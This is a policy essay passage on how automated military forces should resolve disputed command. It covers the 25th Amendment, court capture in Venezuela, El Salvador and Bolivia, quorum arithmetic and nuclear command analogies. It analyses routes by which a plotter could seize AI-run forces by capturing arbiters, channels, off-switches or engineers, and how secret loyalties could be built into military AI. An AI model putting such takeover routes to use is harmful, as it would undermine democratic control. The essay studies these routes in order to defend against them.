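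The rule therefore favours the vice president at first and the president at the end. Nine officials can keep a president out of command for up to 25 days after his reply, or 27 if Congress has to be recalled. But if every member votes, he needs the votes of only 34 of the 100 senators, or 146 of the 435 representatives, to regain command.

### Three days of conflicting orders

Suppose a president has a stroke. On 1 March the vice president and eight department heads declare him unable to serve. At noon on 2 March the president replies from the hospital that he is well. On 5 March the vice president and the same eight repeat their declaration. Congress is in session and receives the second declaration that day, so it has until 26 March to decide whether he is fit. On each of three days, 1, 3 and 10 March, the president orders an automated brigade into the capital and the vice president orders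 it to stay in barracks.

| Date of the orders | Commander on the best reading | Commander if the president's reply restores him at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Vice president | Vice president |
| 3 March | Vice president | President |
| 10 March | Vice president, unless one house has already voted and fallen short | The same |

The two readings differ only on 3 March, during the four-day window, but a programmer could still get 10 March wrong. If the Senate had voted 60 to 40 on the night of 9 March that the president was unfit, he would already be back in command, because 60 votes is less than two-thirds. Software written to follow the majority would have the brigade obey the wrong person.

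### The four-day window

Section 4 provides that after his reply the president "shall resume the powers and duties of his office unless" the others object within four days. In Kalt and Pozen's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, a pair of commentaries by two law professors, Brian Kalt argues that this does not mean the president resumes power immediately and loses it again if they object, because the text has "unless" and not "until and unless". He notes that several commentators have casually assumed that reading.

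The White House Transition Project also points to two differences in wording. Under Section 3, which covers presidents who step aside voluntarily, such as for surgery, the vice president acts "until" the president sends a second letter. The equivalent passage in Section 4 does not include "until". Section 4 also gives the vice president power "immediately", but does not use that word for the president's return.

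The wording leaves some room to argue that the president regains power at once, but the drafting history leaves much less. Senator Birch Bayh, the amendment's main author, and the attorney general both told hearings in each house that the vice president would keep power during the window. The House also rejected a member's floor proposal to let the president return at once. He would have had little reason to propose it if the text already had that effect.

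The drafters also gave practical reasons. They wanted as few changes of command as possible, and on the other reading the example has two, on 2 and 5 March. They also worried that a deranged president who regained his powers could dismiss the department heads before they repeated their declaration. A Yale Law School clinic's 2018 reader's guide reaches the same conclusion about the window, as the White House Transition Project notes.

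This is probably as settled as the meaning of an unused provision can be. Yet the White House's contingency plans under Ronald Reagan, George H.W. Bush and Bill Clinton called the point "unclear", although they leaned towards the vice president. The Transition Project traces the doubt largely to three memos from the 1970s. A junior political aide wrote one, and the writer of another admitted he had not searched the record exhaustively. The Clinton plan included a draft letter for a returning president that seems to assume he regains his powers immediately. In a crisis, staff would probably turn to that letter before the congressional debates. After the attempt on Reagan's life in 1981, White House officials were confused about what steps to take.

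Kalt expects a defiant president to read Section 4 in his own favour and to have little interest in its history. The president might claim to dismiss the cabinet and name loyal replacements. The country would then have two people claiming to control the presidency and two groups claiming to be the cabinet. Kalt hopes Congress or the courts would step in quickly.

The better reading also has a small gap. The drafters agreed that the president need not wait four days if the vice president accepts that he has recovered, but they didn't make clear whether the department heads could restore him over the vice president's objection. In the example, eight department heads signed the declaration and seven didn't. If one of the eight changed her mind on 3 March, a majority might support the president. The Transition Project suggests that would be enough to restore him, by analogy with the rule that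 one house of Congress can do so, but proposes that government lawyers settle the point in advance.

### Which officials count

Acting secretaries' place in the line of succession is unclear, and so is whether they can take part in declaring a president unable to serve under Section 4 of the 25th Amendment. Most of the legislators who discussed this in 1965 thought acting heads could take part, but Bayh said at one point that they could not. The Justice Department's lawyers have said only that acting heads "might be entitled" to. Krishnamurthi and Salib, in *Principal Officers and the Function of Section 4 of the 25th Amendment*, describe a narrow scholarly consensus that acting heads count, and then complicate it.

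Whether acting heads count matters most if the president dismisses cabinet members. Nothing in the amendment stops him from doing so before the first declaration, and Kalt treats the power to fire suspected plotters as part of a design that protects presidents who can fight back. In a loose precedent, Wilson dismissed his secretary of state for calling cabinet meetings while Wilson was ill, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment*, by John Feerick, who helped draft the amendment. A president could replace eight disloyal secretaries with eight loyal stand-ins if acting heads count, or dismiss the eight and leave their votes unused if they don't.

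On the better reading, the power to dismiss passes to the vice president after the first declaration, along with the other presidential powers. The Transition Project states that an acting president can formally exercise any presidential power. A vice president who feared losing his majority before the second declaration could therefore try to replace wavering cabinet members. The drafters worried that a president would use the time between declarations to change who decides, but whoever holds command during that time faces the same temptation.

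A president can't dismiss the vice president, whose agreement Section 4 always requires. This makes the procedure hard to start, and impossible if the vice presidency is vacant or its holder is also incapacitated. (The line of succession names the next person in order, but it doesn't give that person the vice president's part in declaring an inability.)

### Calls to use Section 4, and proposals for another body

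Politicians have called for Section 4 to be used against presidents of both parties. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, the House asked Vice President Mike Pence to invoke it against Donald Trump, and he refused. In 2024 the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, suggested that Joe Biden's cabinet consider it. In April 2026, after Trump threatened to destroy Iran's civilisation, more than 70 Democrats in Congress called for his removal on grounds of mental unfitness, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why invoking the 25th Amendment to oust Trump would never work* (2026). In March, Trump himself had told a cabinet meeting that if he revealed his plans for Iran, "they'd institute the 25th Amendment", as PBS News' *Could the 25th Amendment be invoked against Trump?* reports.

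Opponents think these calls misuse a provision meant for incapacity. The legal commentator Ilya Shapiro called them a "political reflex". The Yale clinic takes a middle position in Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026). It argues that a documented pattern of highly erratic decisions might be enough to invoke the provision if the officials also consulted doctors who knew the president's condition, but that a policy dispute never would be.

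Section 4 also lets Congress replace the department heads with "such other body" as it may create by law. Representative Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, proposed one in 2017, in 2020 and again in April 2026. His latest bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties* (2026), would create a commission of seventeen. Party leaders in Congress would choose eight doctors, four of them psychiatrists, and eight former senior officials, four from each party. Those sixteen would elect a seventeenth member as chair. Serving politicians, federal employees and soldiers could not be members, so the president could not dismiss any member. Both houses of Congress could pass a resolution ordering an examination of the president, which the commission would have 72 hours to carry out and another 72 to report on. If the president refused to be examined,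 the commission could take that into account.

Raskin argues that the country has 535 members of Congress but only one president, and should have created such a body when the amendment passed. The bill had 50 original cosponsors, all Democrats. It went to two House committees and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A president can veto a bill creating the body, so Congress would probably need two-thirds of each house to create one during a dispute.

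*Ranking Member Raskin Introduces Legislation Establishing Independent Commission on Presidential Capacity*, from the Office of Rep. Jamie Raskin, states that the vice president could act with either the cabinet or the commission. Bayh, however, told the Senate that another body would replace the cabinet, because senators had worried about two bodies working at once. If Bayh was right, the bill has a serious drawback, because it would remove the faster route. Bayh wanted Section 4 to cover a president who was unconscious for half an hour while missiles were on their way. Eight department heads can agree by telephone within minutes, but the bill has the commission examine the president only after both houses have voted. If Raskin's office is right, the vice president could still act quickly with the cabinet, but a vice president who failed to persuade one body could try the other.

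### Ecuador, 1997

Ecuador had a much lower threshold. In February 1997, after six months in office, President Abdalá Bucaram faced huge protests over price rises and corruption. His opponents in Congress lacked the two-thirds needed to impeach him. But the constitution also let Congress declare a president physically or mentally incapable, and it set no special majority for that. On 6 February Congress voted 44 to 34 to remove him for mental incapacity, although no doctor had examined him.

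Congress then named its own leader, Fabián Alarcón, as interim president. The vice-president, Rosalía Arteaga, claimed the office, and the constitution was unclear about who should succeed the president. Bucaram said he was still president and stayed in the palace. The armed forces at first declined to choose among the three, then withdrew their support from Bucaram. Under a deal between politicians and generals, Arteaga held the office for two days, until Congress elected Alarcón on 11 February.

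Three rules that designers might give an automated force would each have produced a different commander that week. A force that obeyed the sitting executive would have followed Bucaram, one that obeyed the legislature would have followed Alarcón, and one that used a conventional line of succession would have followed Arteaga. Bucaram would have won under Section 4's threshold, since only 56 per cent of those voting found him incapable. Section 4 also specifies who acts as president while Congress deliberates, and Ecuador had no such rule.

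### Choosing the interim commander

Any arbiter that takes time to decide needs a rule for who commands until it rules, and that rule always favors someone. An American president can still use his powers while the Senate tries his impeachment. South Korea suspends an impeached president, so its Assembly could change the acting commander-in-chief twice in December 2024 before any court had ruled. Section 4 of the US Twenty-fifth Amendment also takes command from the president before the dispute is settled.

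Section 4's choice is defensible mainly because the process is so hard to start. The president picked his running mate and appointed the department heads, so if nine of these people agree that he is unfit, something is probably wrong. The same judgment from a bare majority of political opponents would be much weaker evidence. It seems reasonable for the interim rule to transfer command at once only when a challenge needs the support of people with little to gain from it. In the invented case, the speaker's message should not transfer command by itself, because she sent it alone and would become president if the brigade believed her.

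An encoded rule must also specify which event changes the commander. Under Section 4, command changes when the declaration is sent, but a brigade can only detect when it arrives. If someone jams the brigade's communications for three hours after the declaration is sent, it will keep obeying a president who has lost command. A forged declaration could make it stop obeying the president while he still holds command, so it would need to verify nine people's consent and have an up-to-date list of who heads each department.

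Limiting the interim commander's powers would make mistakes about these points less harmful. The vice president could direct the country's defence but not dismiss department heads until Congress had voted, although imposing that limit on American officials might require a constitutional amendment. If the brigade also refused orders from either claimant for new deployments at home, it would stay in barracks on 3 March even if its programmers had misread the word "unless".

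## Whether naming one arbiter makes it the target of a coup

An automated force that obeys a court's ruling on who commands it will keep obeying the court after someone has bribed, threatened or replaced the judges. The same is true of any encoded arbiter, so whoever controls the arbiter controls the force. A plotter who once needed the cooperation of soldiers would need to control only the arbiter, and because the rule is public, plotters know which institution to target.

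In an appendix on ambiguous cases, Forethought considers having developers appoint a committee to interpret the rules that AI systems follow, and training the systems to predict the committee's judgments and act on them. Forethought warns that if powerful, widely used systems deferred to the committee completely, its members could stage a coup simply by issuing judgments. Courts have roughly the same role in interpreting the law, but Forethought argues that they don't have that power today because people would stop deferring to them if their rulings became unreasonable enough. For example, if a supreme court baselessly claimed legislative and executive power for itself, the army would probably not obey.

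Forethought also sees dangers in doing without a committee. If the systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, they might act on intentions that no other reader could find in the text. If the systems decide for themselves what the text reasonably means, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought thinks it more promising to have AI predict what the committee would say if all its members were sane and acting in good faith, though it admits this is less well defined.

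### Four targets

A plotter can attack the arbiter, the leader whom the forces already obey, the channel that carries the arbiter's rulings to them, or the people who can change the rule, such as the engineers who maintain the software and the officials who direct them. In a simple model, each target has a difficulty, which combines money, time and the risk of exposure, and the plotter picks the easiest. If the difficulties are L for the leader, A for the arbiter, C for the channel and R for the rule-changers, the difficulty of a coup is min(L, A, C, R).

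*Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) gives examples of governments using several of these routes against courts. In Burundi in 2015, the constitutional court let the president run for a third term. The court's vice-president fled to Rwanda and said that several judges had received death threats before changing their votes. In Poland, after the constitutional tribunal struck down laws that weakened it, the prime minister attacked the channel by declining to publish the rulings. In Nicaragua in 2009, the president's allies avoided notifying three opposition judges of a case about term limits and seated substitutes in their place. The six-member chamber then ruled unanimously for the president.

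The table gives invented figures for an invented country. The government has 50 points of protection to allocate, and each point makes one target one point harder to attack.

| Target | Cost at first | All 50 points on the arbiter | 50 points spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Arbiter | 30 | 80 | 55 |
| Channel | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| People who can change the rule | 40 | 40 | 55 |
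| **Cheapest target** | **30** | **40** | **55** |

A plotter initially targets the arbiter. If the government spends all 50 points of protection on bodyguards and secure tenure for the judges, the plotter bribes the engineers instead, and a coup becomes only 10 points harder. Spreading the same 50 points over the three weakest targets makes a coup 25 points harder.

How hard each target is to compromise depends on who is plotting. A foreign intelligence service may find the channel easiest. A president planning a self-coup is already the leader, so he only has to keep the arbiter from naming someone else. He may also have appointed both the judges and the officials in charge of the software. The model leaves out the possibility that one election victory can make several targets easy to compromise at once.

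The formula min(L, A, C, R) also leaves out the soldiers. With a human army, a plotter who controls the court still has to get enough officers to act on its rulings. If that adds P to the difficulty of a takeover, the total is min(L, A, C, R) + P. With P at 50, the total for the unprotected country in the first column would be 80, and automating its army would cut that to 30, even if the judges were no easier to corrupt. So the loss of P may matter more than the naming of an arbiter, though a named arbiter is also much more useful to a plotter once P is gone.

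### How governments have captured courts

Landau and Dixon use the term abusive judicial review for constitutional rulings that intentionally attack the core of electoral democracy. In the weak form, judges approve a government action that undermines democracy. In the strong form, the judges undermine it themselves, for instance by abolishing a term limit. Governments can curb a court by cutting its powers or budget, or they can pack it with allies. A curbed court can no longer obstruct the government, but a packed court that keeps its powers is much more useful to the government. This suggests that plotters would want to keep an encoded arbiter strong and fill it with their own people.

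Venezuela's rulers captured the Supreme Tribunal in stages. Casal (2020), in *The Constitutional Chamber and the Erosion of Democracy in Venezuela*, dates the start to December 1999, when a constituent assembly allied to President Hugo Chávez appointed all the judges overnight. A year later legislators replaced those who had shown some independence. A 2004 law raised the number of judges from 20 to 32. Electing a judge required two-thirds of the National Assembly, but a simple majority was enough if four sessions failed to produce two-thirds (Salinas Rivera and Andreu-Guzmán, 2017, *The Supreme Court of Justice of Venezuela*). According to a study that Landau and Dixon cite, the tribunal never ruled against the national government between 2005 and 2014.

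A captured court decided who held Venezuela's presidency in 2013. Chávez had won re-election but was abroad for medical treatment when his new term began. The Supreme Tribunal's Constitutional Chamber ruled that he was still carrying out his duties and did not need to be sworn in, which kept his vice-president, Nicolás Maduro, in office. After Chávez died, the chamber let Maduro run for president while serving as interim president. It then dismissed the challenges to his narrow victory without hearing the evidence. An automated army that obeyed the court would have accepted Maduro throughout.

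On 6 December 2015 the opposition won 112 of the Assembly's 167 seats, just enough for a two-thirds majority. The outgoing majority had about a month left. Thirteen judges took early retirement, and two of them later said all thirteen had been pressured to leave. By 23 December the Assembly had filled the vacancies by simple majority. (Landau and Dixon count twelve new judges.) Casal calls this re-packing an already captured court, since its purpose was to stop the opposition from choosing the next judges.

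Before the end of December the tribunal suspended four newly elected members, three of them from the opposition, which cost the opposition its two-thirds majority. In March 2016 it barred the new Assembly from reviewing the thirteen appointments, as JURIST's *Venezuela high court bans national congress from investigating judicial appointments* (2016) reported. It also held the Assembly in contempt for seating the suspended members and declared its acts invalid. Casal found that the judges annulled all but one of the laws the Assembly sent to the president from January 2016. In late 2016 they let Maduro issue the national budget by himself.

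In late March 2017 the Constitutional Chamber announced that it would exercise the Assembly's powers itself or choose another body to do so. This is very close to Forethought's example of a ruling that nobody would obey. The attorney general, until then a government loyalist, denounced the decision. On 1 April the judges partly revoked it, which *La nueva farsa del juez constitucional controlado* (Brewer-Carías, 2018) calls a false correction. They withdrew the claim to legislative power but left the contempt finding in place, so the Assembly still could not legislate. *Unconstitutional Ex Officio Judicial Review* (Brewer-Carías, 2021) reports that when the Assembly challenged Maduro's right to a new term in 2019, the chamber issued five more rulings against the Assembly without anyone bringing a case.

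El Salvador's legislature captured the country's constitutional court in one day. President Nayib Bukele's party had won 56 of the 84 seats in the Legislative Assembly, exactly the two-thirds needed to remove a judge. On 1 May 2021, the new Assembly's first day, 64 members voted to replace all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber. The judges ruled the vote unconstitutional, and the Assembly responded by dismissing the attorney general too (Webber, 2021, *In El Salvador, new legislative assembly dismisses all constitutional chamber judges*). *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General* (El Faro, 2021) reports that police officers escorted the replacements to their offices. A UN expert on judicial independence complained that the Assembly had acted within a few hours and without minimum due process (OHCHR, 2021).

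Four months later, on 3 September, the new judges ruled that a president could serve two consecutive terms. They reasoned that the people should decide whether to keep a president, according to Gavarrete, Lazo and colleagues (2021), in *Ruling on Bukele Reelection Prompts US Comparisons to Venezuela*. The judges ordered the electoral tribunal to let a sitting president run for a second term, Renteria (2021) reported, and the tribunal's president said he would comply. Bukele won a second term in 2024.

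For some hours on 1 May, El Salvador had two sets of constitutional judges. An automated force would have followed the old judges' ruling against the Assembly if it still held their keys, or the new judges if its list of keys changed whenever the Assembly voted. So even with a named court, whoever updates that list may decide the outcome.

Bolivia's government took longer to gain influence over its constitutional court. Bolivians elect their constitutional judges, but only from lists drawn up by the legislature, which President Evo Morales's party dominated. Landau and Dixon note that four of the seven judges elected in 2011 had held posts in his administration. In 2014 legislators began impeaching three judges who had ruled against the government, and all three eventually lost their seats.

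The tribunal had already held that Morales's first term did not count towards the term limit because it began before the 2009 constitution. In 2015 it let him seek another term through the easiest kind of amendment, which still needed a referendum. Voters narrowly rejected it in February 2016. In November 2017 the judges, who had been elected six years earlier, set the limit aside altogether, ruling that it violated international human rights law. The Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional experts, later found no support for that view.

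### What defenders of a named arbiter can reply

In Côte d'Ivoire, too, an ally of the president led the Constitutional Council that overturned his defeat. None of these governments had an automated army, so encoded arbiters can't have caused what happened. Politicians want to control courts because courts already decide who may run and who has won.

People have sometimes kept a captured court's ruling from having its intended effect. In 2012 Senegal's top judges, all appointed by President Abdoulaye Wade, let him run for a third term. Opponents called it a constitutional coup, and he lost the election. In Bolivia, a court ruling allowed Evo Morales to run again in 2019. After a disputed count and weeks of protest, police units mutinied, the army's commander urged him to resign, and he did. His supporters call that a coup, so it is not a clear example of officers defending the constitution,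 but it shows how much the effect of a favourable ruling still depended on other people.

Defenders can also say that capturing a court is slower and easier to notice than seizing a barracks. Bolivia's judges took years to deliver what Morales wanted, and each step was public. Landau and Dixon recommend slowing capture further by dividing appointments among several institutions. In Colombia, for example, the president and two high courts each nominate candidates for a third of the constitutional court's seats, and the Senate chooses among them. Landau and Dixon call such designs speed bumps because almost any movement that stays in power long enough can take over a court.

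The other two countries offer little support for the idea that taking over a court is slow. Venezuela's outgoing majority installed thirteen judges within 17 days of losing an election, and El Salvador's Assembly installed its judges in one evening. A public vote also doesn't guarantee that people will recognise the danger. Landau and Dixon argue that governments use courts partly because a judge's ruling makes an attack on democracy less visible and seem more legitimate. The takeover of the Salvadoran court was obvious, and foreign governments condemned it, but the new judges stayed.

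Designers could slow the capture of a court by having the forces ignore a new judge's key for a year. In El Salvador, this would have let the old judges decide who commands the forces for a year after the Assembly replaced them. It would have helped little in Venezuela, where the judges who already held valid keys had been siding with the government for a decade.

Leaving the arbiter unnamed would shift the target to the engineers who write the software. When two claimants give conflicting orders, the vehicles will still do something, and whoever wrote or last updated the software will have decided what. That makes the engineers more valuable to a plotter, and they have no secure tenure, no public hearings and probably no bodyguards. In the invented country, removing the arbiter, the cheapest target, seems to raise the cost of a coup from 30 to 40, but the engineers' cost may well fall below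 30. Venezuelans at least knew who their judges were and could read the rulings. This is a good argument for naming an arbiter, though not for obeying it unconditionally.

### Who can still refuse

Whether a named arbiter is safer than an unnamed one depends above all on whether anyone can still refuse to carry out its rulings after someone captures it. Venezuela's judges gave up part of their claim to legislative power within days, after an official they needed turned against them and foreign governments protested. Their other rulings held where nobody could effectively refuse them. Casal observes that the court remained useful to the government after losing its legitimacy because it came to rely on force instead of judicial authority. An automated army would supply that force without any soldier having to accept the court's authority.

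The software could refuse some rulings itself. Under Forethought's good-faith variant, the brigade would ignore a ruling that no honest court could have made, such as the March 2017 ruling. But captured judges seldom write anything so crude. Bolivia's judges cited human rights law, and El Salvador's appealed to the will of the people. Venezuela's struck down an amnesty for political prisoners by citing limits that other courts had developed to stop military regimes from pardoning their own torturers. To catch these rulings, a model would have to reject respectable legal arguments on its own judgment.

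The law-following agents that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would face the same difficulty, because a captured court can declare an order lawful. An agent would then have to choose between the court's ruling and its own reading of the constitution.

Passing orders through many officers is one way for people to keep the power to refuse. Forethought also suggests leaving the response to domestic insurrections entirely to human soldiers, and wiring in a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. Each of these would restore some of the difficulty P that automation removed.

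An off-switch for the automated forces gives a plotter something new to attack. Whoever holds it can disable the army, which is enough for a coup if he has a few hundred armed men of his own. Splitting the switch among several holders makes it harder to steal but slower to use. A quorum rule, under which several independent bodies must approve a ruling, would force the plotter to capture more than one of them, but it would add little protection if one party had appointed them all.

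Human refusal is not reliable either. Salvadoran police could have obeyed the judges' last ruling and kept the replacements out, but instead escorted them in. Few people may want to refuse a president who has high approval and two-thirds of the legislature. The power to refuse therefore protects a country only while enough of the people who hold it disagree with whoever has captured the arbiter, and an army that can act without those people removes even that protection.

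Before a crisis, a government could test how much of this protection it has left. Forethought recommends testing AI systems on absurd cases, and these tests could also include the people around the systems. The court would use its genuine keys to sign a ruling that made the chief justice commander of the army. Observers would then record who noticed, who had the means to stop the vehicles, and how far the vehicles got before they were stopped.

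## Whether the decision can be divided without deadlock

A country could make its automated forces harder to hijack by having several institutions settle a disputed command together. Under a quorum rule, the forces accept a ruling only if a minimum number of independent bodies approve it. For example, the rule might require approval from three of five bodies, such as the supreme court, the parliament, the electoral commission, a council of regional governors and a panel of retired judges. A plotter who had captured the court would then still need two more approvals. But requiring more approvals also increases the risk that they won't all arrive in time.

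### The quorum calculation

Suppose a plotter has captured each body with probability p, and that capturing one makes the others no easier to capture. The chance that he holds at least k of them is a binomial sum:

P(at least k of n captured) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bodies out of n. With five bodies and p = 0.1, the chance that he holds exactly three is C(5, 3) × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081. Adding the chances that he holds four (0.00045) or five (0.00001) gives a 0.00856 chance that he holds at least three.

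The same formula gives the risk of deadlock, which occurs when fewer than k bodies can meet and answer in time. This example assumes that each body can do so with probability 0.8. Both inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

| Approvals needed out of five | Chance that captured bodies are enough | Chance that too few bodies answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
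| 3 | 0.009 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.67 |

A single arbiter with the same figures would be captured 10 per cent of the time and fail to answer 20 per cent of the time. Requiring three approvals out of five lowers both rates, so dividing the decision need not make deadlock more likely. This works only if each body is more likely to be honest than captured, and more likely to answer than not.

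Three is also the smallest majority of five. If two approvals were enough, the court and the electoral commission could name the president while the parliament and the governors named the speaker, and the brigade would have two valid rulings.

The table assumes that honest bodies agree, but they may disagree in a hard dispute. If each available body backs the claimant with the better case nine times out of ten, that claimant fails to get three approvals about 14 per cent of the time.

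A plotter may also prefer no ruling. A president whose vehicles already surround the parliament gains from a stalemate, so he only has to capture enough bodies to block a decision. This is easiest when the decision must be unanimous. If the rule requires approval from three of the five bodies, he needs to capture three, and the chance that he has done so is 0.009. If it requires all five, he needs only one, and the chance is 0.41.

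### When one person appoints several of the bodies

The low capture figures depend heavily on the assumption that each body is captured independently. Suppose the president appoints the members of three of the five bodies and is corrupt with probability 0.05. If he is corrupt, he controls all three, so the three-approval rule fails with probability at least 0.05, about six times the figure in the table. Adding the ordinary risk of capture when he is honest brings the total to about 0.058.

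Requiring a fourth approval would cut the capture risk to about 0.01 but raise the risk of deadlock to 0.26. Removing the president's power to appoint one of the three bodies would cut the capture risk to about 0.02 and leave the risk of deadlock at 0.06. Changing who makes the appointments is therefore the better remedy, at least with these numbers. Germany's joint committee applies a similar idea by drawing its members from rival parties and from sixteen states.

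Separate appointers are not always independent, though, because one party may control several of them. Bukele's party controlled both the presidency and the legislature when it replaced El Salvador's constitutional judges. Several bodies may also become unavailable at the same time. A 5 per cent chance that one attack on the capital leaves three bodies unable to act raises the risk of deadlock from 6 per cent to about 11 per cent.

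### Always and never

Designers of nuclear command systems have faced a similar trade-off for decades. Peter Feaver's *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) calls it the always/never dilemma. A country must always be able to use its weapons, even after a devastating attack, or an enemy will be tempted to strike first. It must also never use them by accident or without authority. Measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. For example, giving lower-level commanders authority in advance makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed but unauthorised use more likely. A quorum rule fails the "always" requirement if it deadlocks and the "never" requirement if it is captured.

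In the United States, nobody else has to approve a president's order. Feaver told PBS that there is no two-man rule at the very top. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) rejects proposals to add a second approver. The usual candidate, the defense secretary, is a weak check because the president appoints them. If the secretary were dead, out of reach or unwilling, the country might be unable to respond to an attack. She adds that an unelected official's veto over the commander-in-chief would probably be unconstitutional.

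Her practical objections are strong against a two-person rule but weaker against a quorum. With the illustrative figures, two people who must both agree will deadlock 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for three out of five, and the two rules have nearly the same risk of capture. Relying on one person is also risky because that person may be unavailable. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his nuclear codes, and the FBI later found the codes in a hospital bin. The constitutional objection is also weaker when the panel is deciding who the president is, because it isn't overruling a president's order.

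The comparison with nuclear weapons is of limited use. According to War on the Rocks, a defence website, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it. This rule assumes that everyone knows who the legitimate authority is, but the two claimants disagree about that.

Feaver's warning about human behaviour may be more useful to designers. He describes a "paradox of control", in which tight restrictions lead subordinates to find work-arounds that their superiors don't know about or fully understand. Members of a panel might leave their keys with an aide, or sign blank approvals before a holiday. If three bodies keep their keys in the same office, a plotter could steal all three by breaking into that office. Feaver also notes that engineers have long been able to remove people from the launch sequence entirely, and that every generation of leaders has thought this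 foolhardy.

### Several officials, a court veto or a random panel

Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve orders before large groups of weapons can act together, with more approvers for larger changes in strategic objectives. This suits a disputed command, because accepting a new commander is about as large a change as a force can make. But Forethought envisions high-ranking officials as the approvers, and presidents usually appoint such officials. The approvers would need to be people whom the president can neither choose nor dismiss.

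If a court could also veto unlawful orders, as Forethought suggests, designers would have to decide whether its silence counts as consent. Suppose the court joins the five bodies, with the same illustrative figures. If its approval is required, the risk of capture falls from about 0.009 to 0.0009, but the risk of deadlock rises to 0.25. If silence counts as consent, the court's absence causes no deadlock, but the risk of capture falls only to about 0.002, because a plotter can get past the court by cutting the judges' telephone lines. In either case, a captured court could veto legitimate orders.

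American policy currently leaves little room for outside vetoes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the June 2026 White House memorandum makes the military chain of command, not external regulators, accountable for AI. But the memorandum requires the Pentagon to review its autonomous-weapons directive every year, so a later version of the directive could include shared approval. A statute would be better because, as Forethought points out, the Pentagon could rescind a directive at any time.

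O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that random panels of district judges from around the country be the first to hear disputes about the law governing AI agents. They argue that leaving these disputes to a single judge would amplify that judge's unusual views, even if all judges acted in good faith. They cite the three-judge panels that Congress created for certain election cases, which it thought needed an unusual degree of public acceptance.

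Drawing judges at random makes bribery harder, because a plotter doesn't know whom to bribe until the dispute has begun. If he has already captured a tenth of all judges, they will form a majority on a panel of three about 3 per cent of the time. A random draw helps much less against a president who has spent years appointing loyal judges. If 60 per cent of judges would side with him regardless of the law, they will form a majority on a panel of three 65 per cent of the time and on a panel of nine 73 per cent of the time, so a larger panel helps only if most judges are honest.

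The draw also needs protection. If officials replace any judge who can't be reached, a plotter could keep blocking contact with unfriendly judges until the draw produced a panel he liked.

### More approvals at home than abroad

A country could require fewer approvals for using automated forces against a foreign attack than for deploying them at home. One commander could order them to repel an attack from abroad, while three of the five bodies would have to approve any deployment at home. Delay is most dangerous in a foreign war, and a coup needs forces at home. Police and human soldiers could deal with a riot while the five bodies conferred.

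Forethought suggests a stricter division, though it calls the idea more speculative. Human soldiers would handle domestic insurrections, and fully autonomous weapons could operate at home only against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems. Forethought's later policy paper also mentions geofencing, which is software that limits where a machine can operate.

An exception for invaders gives claimants a reason to say that there has been an invasion. Knight-Boyle discusses a similar difficulty in a proposal by Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, under which the defense secretary would certify that a nuclear order is valid and the attorney general would certify that it is legal, except "under conditions of enemy attack". Officials would then have to agree on whether those conditions existed, possibly within minutes. Basing the number of approvals on where the machines are going, rather than on who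 is said to be there, would be safer. Even so, someone could feed the machines false satellite positions or edit the map that contains the fence.

Annett and Giordano argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that by the time an AI asks a person to approve a particular strike, it is already far too late. Since no panel can approve each shot, the five bodies would have to approve the deployment beforehand, along with standing rules on where the brigade may go and when it may fire.

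### Dividing the forces and their suppliers

Forethought's idea of passing orders through many officers would also divide control of the weapons. Each lower-level officer would command a small group, and a general could use a large force only through them.

Dividing the force also gives a plotter more commanders to target. Suppose ten commanders each control a tenth of it, and he captures each with probability 0.1. He has a 65 per cent chance of capturing at least one, compared with a 10 per cent chance of capturing a sole commander who controls the whole force. Losing a tenth is much less serious if the other nine units will stop the captured one. If they do nothing in a crisis, a tenth may be enough for the plot to succeed, as in Davidson's example.

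Forethought also wants several companies to supply military AI, so that no single developer could build a secret loyalty into all of it. This safeguard fails if every supplier builds on models from the same AI project. If the models come from separate projects, the systems could also monitor one another.

The US government has begun to use more suppliers, mainly for continuity. According to Bloomberg's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026), security agencies must now prioritize working with more than one AI provider, and Anthropic had until recently been the only one approved for classified military use. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House also promises models from multiple vendors. The Pentagon added two models to its AI portal in August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). In September, it expected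 to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

Having more suppliers doesn't necessarily make the forces independent of any one of them. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models. They cite reports that the Pentagon was relying more on OpenAI and struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

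The suppliers also share a customer, the government. The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A company whose models refused a president's orders might therefore lose its contract, while more compliant rivals kept theirs. Having several suppliers thus offers much less protection against a corrupt president than it may offer against a corrupt developer.

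### A foreign attack during a deadlock

Even a 6 per cent chance of deadlock is worrying, because an enemy might well time an attack to coincide with a disputed succession. Feaver warns against command systems that "fail impotent, rather than merely fail safe". Forethought accepts that safeguards may slow the adoption of military AI, and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

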